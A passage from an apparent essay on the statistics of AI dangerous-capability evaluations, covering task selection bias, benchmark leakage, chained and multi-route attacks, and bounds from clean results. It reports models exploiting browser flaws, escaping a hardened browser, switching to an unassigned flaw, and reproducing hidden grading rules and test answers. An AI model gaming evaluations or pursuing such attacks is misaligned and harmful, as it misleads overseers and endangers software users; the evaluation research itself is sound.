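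Luck in which tasks a team happens to write causes random error, and the team's tendency to write certain kinds of tasks causes selection bias. Adding tasks reduces random error, and the scatter of the task scores shows how large it is. The scatter doesn't show how large the selection bias is, and a larger test by the same team has just as much of it. A superpopulation interval covers only random error, because the imagined supply of tasks reflects the same tendencies as the test.

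NIST similarly warns in its draft guidance on benchmarks that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, which can cause "random or systematic variations" (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

### How tasks get into a test

Specialists write tasks that are gradable, safe to run and within budget. The team later drops some of them, and others leak into training data. The table shows whether each step usually raises or lowers the score relative to one on threat-relevant tasks.

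| Step | Effect on the score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks that a program or answer key can grade | Raises it | Such tasks have clear goals, and the model can often check its own progress |
| Replacing dangerous work with a harmless stand-in | Either | The stand-in may be easier or harder than the real task |
| Choosing short, cheap tasks | Raises it | Models do worse on long tasks |
| Limiting the time or number of steps | Lowers it | A determined attacker would let the model continue |
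| Dropping tasks that models already solve | Lowers it | The harder tasks remain |
| Leaks into training data | Raises it | The model can recall answers |

A single test can combine several of these effects. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) describe the public test they built, on which Astra later scored 100%. It consists of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all reported since 2024. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the code change that fixed it. The task is therefore easier than an attack from scratch, because the model does not have to find the flaw.

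Other choices make the tasks harder. Lee and Brumley picked V8 because it is widely used and heavily defended, and they left its defences on, whereas some earlier tests used small programs or switched defences off. Runs also end after 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. In May 2026, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws. Among eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did this, for one flaw and only with its developer's own software.

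Dropping solved tasks from a test set can badly distort a score. Suppose a team writes 100 tasks and last year's model solves 40 of them. The team discards those 40, because a task that every model solves no longer helps compare models. A new model would solve 70 of the original 100, including all 40 discarded tasks. It solves 30 of the remaining 60, so it scores 50% instead of 70%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar practices. OpenAI built some of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It is also considering retiring two of its four tests for High biological capability, because models may now score too high for the results to be informative. Retiring such tests is sensible for tracking progress, but if a team keeps replacing solved tasks with unsolved ones, scores can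 stay level while capability rises.

These effects work in both directions and evaluators have measured few of them, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Meng's decomposition of the error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

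Here f is the share of the population in the sample, or n/N, and σ is the standard deviation of the values in the population. ρ is the correlation across the population between a unit's value and whether the unit is in the sample, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. He describes ρ as data quality, the factor containing f as data quantity, and σ as problem difficulty.

The formula is exact however the sample arose. Let R be 1 for tasks in the test and 0 for all others, and let G be the model's success rate on a task. The test score is the average of RG divided by the average of R, which is f, so its error equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives the formula.

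For a small example, suppose the threat-relevant population contains 1,000 equally important tasks. The model always solves 500 of them and always fails the other 500, so the true score is 50% and σ is 0.5. The team's test has 60 tasks, of which the model can solve 24. The score is therefore 40%, ten points too low. The three factors are:

- quality: ρ = −0.0505
- quantity: √(0.94/0.06) = 3.96
- difficulty: σ = 0.5

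Their product is −0.10. The correlation looks negligible, and so does the difference in selection rates that caused it. The test includes 4.8% of the tasks the model can solve and 7.2% of those it cannot.

If the team writes 240 tasks with the same habit, the model can solve 96 of them and the score is still 40%. The quantity factor falls to 1.78, but ρ grows in magnitude to −0.112, so the error does not change. The usual interval for new tasks narrows from 28–52%, which contains the true score of 50%, to 34–46%, which does not. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He also measures a biased sample by the size of the random sample with the same average squared error. By that measure, the 240 tasks are equivalent to about 25 randomly sampled tasks.

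A random draw keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N, and makes it as likely to be positive as negative. Without random sampling, even a tiny correlation can cause a large error when the population is large. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people who reported voting for Donald Trump in a large survey about the 2016 election. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are only as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400. If the population in the example had 100,000 tasks instead of 1,000, a correlation of about −0.005 would put the score on 60 tasks ten points too low.

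Meng could calculate ρ because the true vote was known from the election result. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies the same decomposition to vaccination, for which official records exist. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that ρ can't be determined from the sample alone, because the sample contains no values for the units outside it. Evaluators have no equivalent of an election result, so they can use the formula to see how much bias would matter but not to measure it.

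The formula also treats the recorded values as accurate, which can be a mistake if a model refuses to answer. On a 60-question biology test with an indicative threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score was 90.0%. The questions were the same both times, so the gap did not come from how they were selected.

### Old tasks and fresh ones

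Leakage is the easiest of these biases to study, because an evaluator can write new tasks and compare the scores. In a controlled experiment, *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on them, while the much more capable GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%.

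Outside the laboratory, nobody knows exactly what a model has memorised. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and classified 13.8% as contaminated. When the researchers rephrased 100 questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, six models' scores fell by an average of 7.0 points. In law and ethics, where many questions had leaked, they fell by 19.8 points.

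*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports a more recent comparison, using programming tasks. Two models attempted 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, then versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Such drops can reflect added difficulty as well as leakage, because a rephrased question may be harder to understand and a changed programming task may be harder to do. To separate difficulty from leakage, an evaluator would need results on both versions from people or from a model that could not have seen the originals.

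*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports more direct evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote what appeared to be rules from the hidden grading program that were not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one task. After answering a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model at an early stage of training, wrote out other questions from the same test and their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this way.

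To correct for this, the researchers recalculated each score with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

The corrected score is a lower limit, because a model might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.7% when leaked problems are counted as failures. ERNIE solved all six problems that showed no sign of leakage, but six are too few to narrow that range much. A team that discovers a leak late may have to write a new test.

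### Astra on old and new browser flaws

The 20 V8 flaws in OpenAI's second test of Astra affect 13 stable releases of Chrome and became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, the original test | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% |

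Sol's 5.5% is partly a result of the 300-turn limit. With fewer limits, it scored 11.5%.

Leakage may explain part of Astra's 61-point drop, but the two tests differ in other ways. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 new flaws may not let an attacker run code at all under the test conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The scoring is different too. According to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the original score combines the capabilities the model demonstrated over five attempts at each flaw. The new one counts only how often the model achieves the last step, running arbitrary code.

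Sol's score fell even more than Astra's. Sol may also have seen the old flaws, or the new test may be harder. The comparison between the two models is less open to doubt, because both attempted the same new flaws and Astra did far better.

The test set has only 20 flaws. If Astra could always exploit some of them and never the others, a Wilson interval for the share of similar new flaws it could exploit would run from 21% to 60%. That interval covers only random error. All 20 flaws are in one program, and all had already been reported. An attacker may need a flaw that nobody has reported, and such flaws may be harder to find or exploit.

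While working on the 20 flaws, Astra discovered two previously unknown ones and used them in an attack. This was the most important result, although the test was not designed to measure it. Specialists who tested Astra separately found that it could break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". These findings bear on that definition more directly than either percentage does, and they hold regardless of how anyone chose the tasks.

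Irregular, an outside company, tested Astra on a different selection of targets. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives results from FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Across FrontierCyber and the two versions of ExploitBench, Astra's success rates range from 0% to 100%, even though all the tasks involve attacking software.

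### Weighting and sensitivity analysis

An evaluator who suspects that a test has the wrong mix of tasks can reweight the results. This requires a task frame, which lists the types of task in the threat model and the share of the threat that each represents.

After a random draw, this post-stratification corrects a mix that is off by chance. With a hand-written test it has to remove a bias, and it succeeds only if three assumptions hold:

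- The shares are right.
- Every type has some tasks in the test.
- Within each type, the model does about as well on the tested tasks as it would on the untested ones.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because whatever made the team favour certain types may also have influenced which tasks it chose within each type. The types also have to separate tasks the model does well on from tasks it does badly on. Irregular's difficulty labels do this only partly, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

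In the made-up evaluation, the model scored 55% on the short tasks and 16% on the long ones. Suppose a task frame gives the short tasks 50% of the weight, the long ones 30%, and a third type, persuading an employee to reveal a password, the remaining 20%. The test has no tasks of the third type. The first two types contribute 0.5 × 55 + 0.3 × 16 = 32.3 percentage points to the overall score. The third could add anything from 0 to 20, so the overall score lies between 32.3% and 52.3%.

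A sensitivity analysis asks how well the model would have to do on the untested tasks for the overall score to reach the threshold. If u is the weight of the untested part, s the score on the tested part and T the threshold, the answer is

q* = (T − (1 − u)s)/u

In this example, s is 32.3/0.8, or 40.4%. To reach a threshold of 50%, the model would have to succeed on 88.5% of attempts to persuade employees. If an expert considers that implausible, the untested type probably does not change the conclusion.

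The answer depends heavily on how much of the threat is untested and on the random error in the tested part. If the standard error of s is 5.2 points, the upper 95% bound on s is 49%. The table gives q* for both values of s.

| Weight of untested tasks | q* if s is 40.4% | q* if s is 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| 80% | 52.4% | 50.3% |

The right-hand column offers little reassurance. If only 20% of the threat is untested, a 54% success rate on that part would reach the threshold.

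The evaluator can question the other assumptions in the same way. Suppose the frame has no third type, but the test tasks are harder than an attacker's tasks of the same types. With a score of 40.4%, the model would reach the threshold if it did 9.6 points better on the attacker's tasks. A team that has repeatedly discarded solved tasks would find it hard to rule out a gap of that size, since discarding them lowered the score by 20 points in the 100-task example.

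These calculations turn a general doubt about whether the test is representative into a specific question that subject experts can debate, but none of them removes the bias.

### Tests drawn from an operational profile

Software engineers have a more direct way to make tests representative. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. The profile lists each of the system's operations and its probability. In a telephone system example, Musa (1999) assigns a probability of 0.18 to one kind of answered voice call, 0.17 to the same kind of call when nobody answers, and 0.15 to a fax.

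Testers can then draw test cases at random with these probabilities. The failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use, and the random draw justifies the error bar, as in design-based inference. The profile serves as a task frame, but testers select tasks from it at random instead of reweighting tasks they already have.

Even under these favourable conditions, testing can establish only so much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of its failure rate, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

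t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Civil aircraft were supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. From testing alone, engineers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

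In a dangerous capability evaluation, "failure" means that the model succeeds at a harmful task. If it has never succeeded in 1,000 attempts drawn from exactly the right population, the same reasoning gives about even odds of at least one success in the next 1,000. This matters because users may make many more attempts than that once the model is released.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a reliability figure applies only to one environment. At the time, engineers could not predict reliability under one pattern of use from results under another. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) offered a partial solution. It adjusts a worst-case bound on the failure rate according to how much more or less often the new pattern of use runs each segment of the program. This resembles reweighting tasks, but it requires knowing which parts of a program each operation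 uses. Evaluators cannot yet divide a language model's skills into segments this way.

Engineers sometimes rely instead on the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini identify two sources of error in such forecasts: engineers have seen only a sample of the earlier products, and the new product may not belong to the same population. They found no convincing measure of similarity between software products that would show whether it does. Even if it does, a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no earlier knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a developer whose evaluations had been correct for ten models in a row would still face a 1 in 12 chance of an error on the eleventh.

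Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, notes that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. As a result, other doubts had become more important, such as whether the testing software and the procedure for detecting failures were trustworthy. Similarly, AI evaluators can run thousands of attempts cheaply but still have to decide whether the tasks and graders are the right ones.

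### Attackers choose their tasks

An operational profile works because most users don't choose what to do based on whether the software will fail, whereas attackers look for whatever succeeds. Telephone customers, for example, don't choose between voice calls and faxes according to which is more likely to crash the exchange.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, examined whether reliability methods could be extended to security and identified a serious difficulty. Reliability engineers can in principle list every input a program might receive, but nobody can list every attack, because part of an attacker's job is to invent new ones. Attackers also learn from experience. They abandon an approach once it seems exhausted, and attacks nobody had imagined become more likely over time. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security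 never has a fixed operational profile.

With AI models, the attacker's choice depends on what the model can do. Suppose there are three ways into a company's network, and a model's success rates on them are 10%, 20% and 70%. An evaluator who gives them equal weight reports 33%. An attacker who tries all three will soon use only the third, and the relevant figure becomes 70%. If the company then blocks the third route, the attacker has to use the other two, and the figure falls to at most 20%.

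The weights wⱼ in the threat-relevant score, Σ wⱼpⱼ, depend on the success rates pⱼ. Attackers increase the weight of tasks the model does well, and defenders reduce the weight of tasks they know about. A score with fixed weights will usually be too low for attackers who know the model's strengths, and may be too high if defenders also know them and respond first.

A model working as an agent can also make this choice itself. Socket describes one ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and ran code by exploiting that one. This counts as a failure when testing skill on the assigned flaw, but an attacker who only wanted to get in would have succeeded.

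Littlewood and colleagues did not think that these difficulties ruled out probability altogether. An ingenious attack and a freak accident look alike to a system's owner, because nobody anticipated either. They proposed measuring security by effort instead of time, for example by the average effort needed for the next breach. Effort would include the attacker's money, time, skill and prior knowledge. An AI evaluator could similarly report how much effort people need to reach a given goal with the model's help, letting them choose the route. The result would depend less on the evaluator's list of tasks but more on who the testers were and how hard they tried.

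Releasing a model can also change the population. The launch version of Astra refuses to write working exploits but will review code and help patch flaws. If defenders use it widely, some flaws that an evaluator would have put in a task frame before the release will no longer exist a few months later. The 20 flaws in OpenAI's new test are already useful only against people who haven't updated their browsers.

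## Is an average over tasks the right quantity at all?

Each population discussed so far yields an average of success rates. Even with the right tasks and weights, that average may be the wrong quantity to report, because an attack may depend on the individual rates in a different way. If an attack has several stages, the attacker has to complete all of them, so one failed stage stops the attack even when the average is high. When there are many routes to the same goal, the attacker needs only one and may succeed despite a low average.

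### When every stage has to work

Suppose an attack has five stages and a model has an 80% chance of completing each. If the stages are independent, the model has a 33% chance of completing all five (0.8⁵). With ten such stages, the chance falls to 11%, although the average success rate per stage is still 80%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures success on both single tasks and whole attacks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which "only test specific skills in isolation". AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average but finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

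Multiplying the single-exercise success rate across the steps would not have predicted this result. If every step had been an independent task with a 73% success rate, the model would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts. The steps were probably easier than the exercises on average, and a model can often retry a step that fails.

The exact formula for a chain uses conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given success at":

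P(all stages) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2) × …

Suppose half of all targets are badly maintained, so the model completes every stage, and the other half are well maintained, so it completes each stage 60% of the time. Its average is still 80% at each stage, but its chance of completing all five is 54%, compared with 33% if the stages were independent. Dependence can also lower the chance of completing all five. A noisy first stage may alert the defenders, or it may give the attacker the wrong kind of access for the second.

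Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, encountered the access problem when they built three-stage networks from 239 vulnerable programs that an AI agent had already exploited individually. For example, being able to read files on the first machine doesn't help if the next exploit requires running commands there. Their system rejected 92.3% of the proposed combinations because the stages did not fit together, and built the remaining 1,840. An agent that had working exploits for every stage completed 62.4% of these networks. The researchers then tested other agents on the networks that had proved solvable. Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that broke into the first machine failed to finish.

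In the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, slightly fewer participants with language models than without them completed all three central tasks, but Hong and colleagues found higher success rates with language models on four of the five individual tasks. They also divided the work after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The difference in full completions was inconclusive, and the full completion rate describes only a novice who has eight weeks to do everything. The results for individual steps matter more if the novice has longer or can pass the remaining steps to someone else.

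### When any route is enough

Suppose there are twenty routes into a network, and the model has a 5% chance of succeeding with each. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An evaluator who reported the average of 5% would make the model look harmless.

The routes may not be independent. If they all require a skill the model lacks on most days or most targets, they tend to fail together, and having twenty of them adds little. The table gives the possible range for both examples.

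| How successes are related | All of five stages, 80% each | At least one of twenty routes, 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as much as possible | 80% | 5% |
| They are independent | 33% | 64% |
| They coincide as little as possible | 0% | 100% |

When successes tend to occur together, a chain of stages is more likely to succeed, but a set of alternative routes is less likely to include one that works. Testing each stage or route separately can't show which row is closest to the truth.

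An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the model a goal and letting it choose the route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, using routes that AISI had not intended, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI tested all three models without their cyber safeguards. The result directly measures whether a model can succeed by any route, but only on this network.

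### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Three attempts at each of the twenty routes would raise the overall chance from 64% to 95%.

For the five-stage chain, the benefit of retrying depends on where the attacker can restart. Three attempts at the whole chain raise the chance of success from 33% to 70%. If the attacker can instead try each stage up to three times, the success rate per stage rises to 99.2%, and the chance of completing the chain rises to 96%.

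Repeated attempts help an attacker only if failure is partly luck. In the original made-up evaluation, only 12 of the 60 tasks had mixed results. An attacker who makes ten attempts at each task will almost certainly solve all 12 at least once, so the share of tasks solved rises from 42% to 50%, the threshold in that example.

The 30 tasks that the model always failed may not be impossible, since ten failures leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the success rate for any one of them. For a small success rate p, Ye approximates the chance of at least one success in k attempts as between 63% and 100% of kp, as long as kp is no more than 1. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, ten attempts will almost always all fail and make the task look impossible, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

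In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models to measure the effect of repeated sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

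These figures concern a model's refusals more than its capabilities. An automatic judge scored the answers, and with so many answers, even rare grading errors add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 60 tasks and fails them all. If its true success rate on tasks of this kind were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes the chance exactly 5%. For n tasks:

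(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model solves none of 60 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of solving at least one task.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, or 5% for 60 tasks.

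The 4.9% is a bound for the superpopulation. For the fixed set of 60 tasks, the only uncertainty is whether the model would succeed on another attempt at them. After one attempt at each task, the bound for the fixed set is also 4.9%, because the model might have a 4.9% chance of success on every task. If it makes ten attempts at each and fails all 600, the bound for the fixed set falls to 0.5%.

The superpopulation bound could still be 4.9% after those 600 failures, because the model might always solve 4.9% of the tasks in the supply and never solve the rest. A sample of 60 would then contain none of the solvable tasks 5% of the time, however many attempts the model made at each task. Similarly, if the evaluator drew the 60 at random from a bank of 400, the model might be able to solve up to 18 of the 400, or 4.5%.

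A clean result sets no upper limit on harm in the threat-relevant population unless the evaluator assumes some connection between that population and the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a model could fail safely on everything in the test and cause harm on nearly everything outside it.

Kaur's main calculations concern red-team tests, in which evaluators try to make a model give harmful answers. The rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives an upper bound on the harm rate when a test finds no harmful answers. Kaur also calculates how often a test would find no harmful answers from a model with a given harm rate. The table shows some of these false-certification probabilities.

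| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

To keep the probability of seeing no harmful responses below 5%, a test needs 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Of the eight public test suites Kaur checked, seven are large enough for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for 0.1%.

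Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. The eight suites have between a 14.9% and a 59.3% chance of detecting it.

The audit uses only each suite's prompt count and assumes the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, uses 250 safe prompts to check whether models refuse too much, so a clean result on it would be little evidence about harmful answers even if the suite were larger.

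These figures all assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. At a harm rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result would then be roughly 21% instead of 0.5%. Kaur notes that using the reduced number in the formula gives only an approximation, but positive correlation always makes a clean result more likely.

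A failed attempt is much stronger evidence of safety if it would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model. Suppose an expert's testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 4,400 harmless answers to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the previous answers.

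To estimate the 90%, an evaluator has to run the campaign on a model that certainly has the capability. AISI has such a comparison for Zero Energy. Astra solved the network in every completed run, so an impossible test can't explain Sol's failure.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Users send billions of requests to language models every day, so behaviour too rare to appear in a test can still occur often after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviour from smaller samples. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer shows the behaviour. This provides information even about queries the model would refuse nearly every time.

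"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the next tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, to 2.67, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%. For 100,000 queries, the forecast is 1.7%.

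In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to −log(−log p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the line should keep going. They use it to forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries
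- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level
- the aggregate risk, 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), which is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once

The any-route formula gives the aggregate risk when queries replace routes. This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

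A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Most of the tests tracked the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they assumed that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate that assumption.

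To estimate elicitation probabilities from fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Like the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, this weighting corrects for unequal chances of selection. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

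They then used their estimates for some queries to forecast the worst-case risk among others, with good results. However, both sets of queries were rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the test was easier than predicting risk on new subjects. Rewording alone changed some requests' probabilities by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI has tried sampling from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next answer. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour that turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. The method would probably miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million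 conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rarer events by splitting them into stages. For example, the chance of an extremely long answer is the chance of a fairly long one multiplied by the chance that a fairly long answer is extremely long. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and changing it changed the estimates substantially, so they warn against treating the results as rates in deployment.

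### Tests of general skill

A defender of averages could reply that evaluators intend their tasks to be more like exam questions than stages or routes. Exam questions are useful because they reveal an ability that also matters outside the exam. If a single underlying skill determines success on every task, a model with a higher average will also do better on long chains. An average is also less noisy than a count of rare full completions.

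Good evidence supports this view when the aim is to follow progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported an estimate, based on self-contained tasks, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar figure, 4.2 months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI considers cyberattack skills increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. The first two models to finish The Last Ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were also far above the earlier trend on the self-contained tasks.

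The average is less useful for judging whether a model can complete a particular attack, especially once the model has solved most of the tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, but it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. When averages are high, a small difference between them can mean a large difference in the chance of completing an attack with many steps. If a model's success rate on each of 32 independent steps rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing all of them rises from 19% to 72%.

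Averages also hide uneven skills. A model that completes each of five stages 80% of the time has the same average as one that always completes four and never completes the fifth, but the second model can never complete all five. Hong and colleagues found signs of such a weak point in molecular cloning. The language models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents.

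An average over tasks is adequate for ranking models with similar strengths and weaknesses, unless the models solve nearly all the tasks or almost none. It can also help set a threshold if the evaluator has run complete attacks with earlier models and knows the average score at which those attacks began to succeed. That relationship might not hold for a new model with different strengths, so the evaluator would need to run some complete attacks with it too.

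## When does the choice of population flip a go/no-go call?

Suppose a developer has decided that an average score suits its purpose and has set the threshold at 50%. In the version of the made-up evaluation with five attempts at each of 60 tasks, the model scored 42%. The developer can clear the model, which here means releasing it without extra safeguards, or restrict it. The choice depends on what the 42% describes and on the rule for comparing it with the threshold. Three rules are common:

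- **Point estimate:** clear the model if its score is below the threshold, whatever the error bar.
- **Rule-out:** clear it only if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold.
- **Rule-in:** restrict it only if the lower confidence bound is above the threshold.

Engineers use the same rules to check products against a specification. JCGM (2012), a guide from the international committee that sets standards for measurement uncertainty, calls them simple acceptance, guarded acceptance and guarded rejection. Under simple acceptance, a product that measures very close to the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. The guarded rules move the cut-off away from the limit by a margin called the guard band. This makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common.

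The model scored 42%, so it passes under the point-estimate rule whichever population is chosen. It also passes under rule-in, because every lower bound is well below 50%. Whether it passes under rule-out depends on the population. The table gives the one-sided 95% upper bound for each population, which is the score plus 1.645 times the standard error calculated earlier.

| What the 42% describes | Upper bound | Decision under rule-out |
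|---|---|---|
| The same 60 tasks | 44.4% | Clear |
| A bank of 100 tasks | 48.2% | Clear |
| A bank of 400 tasks | 50.6% | Restrict |
| A superpopulation of similar tasks | 51.3% | Restrict |
| A superpopulation of task families | 55.8% | Restrict |

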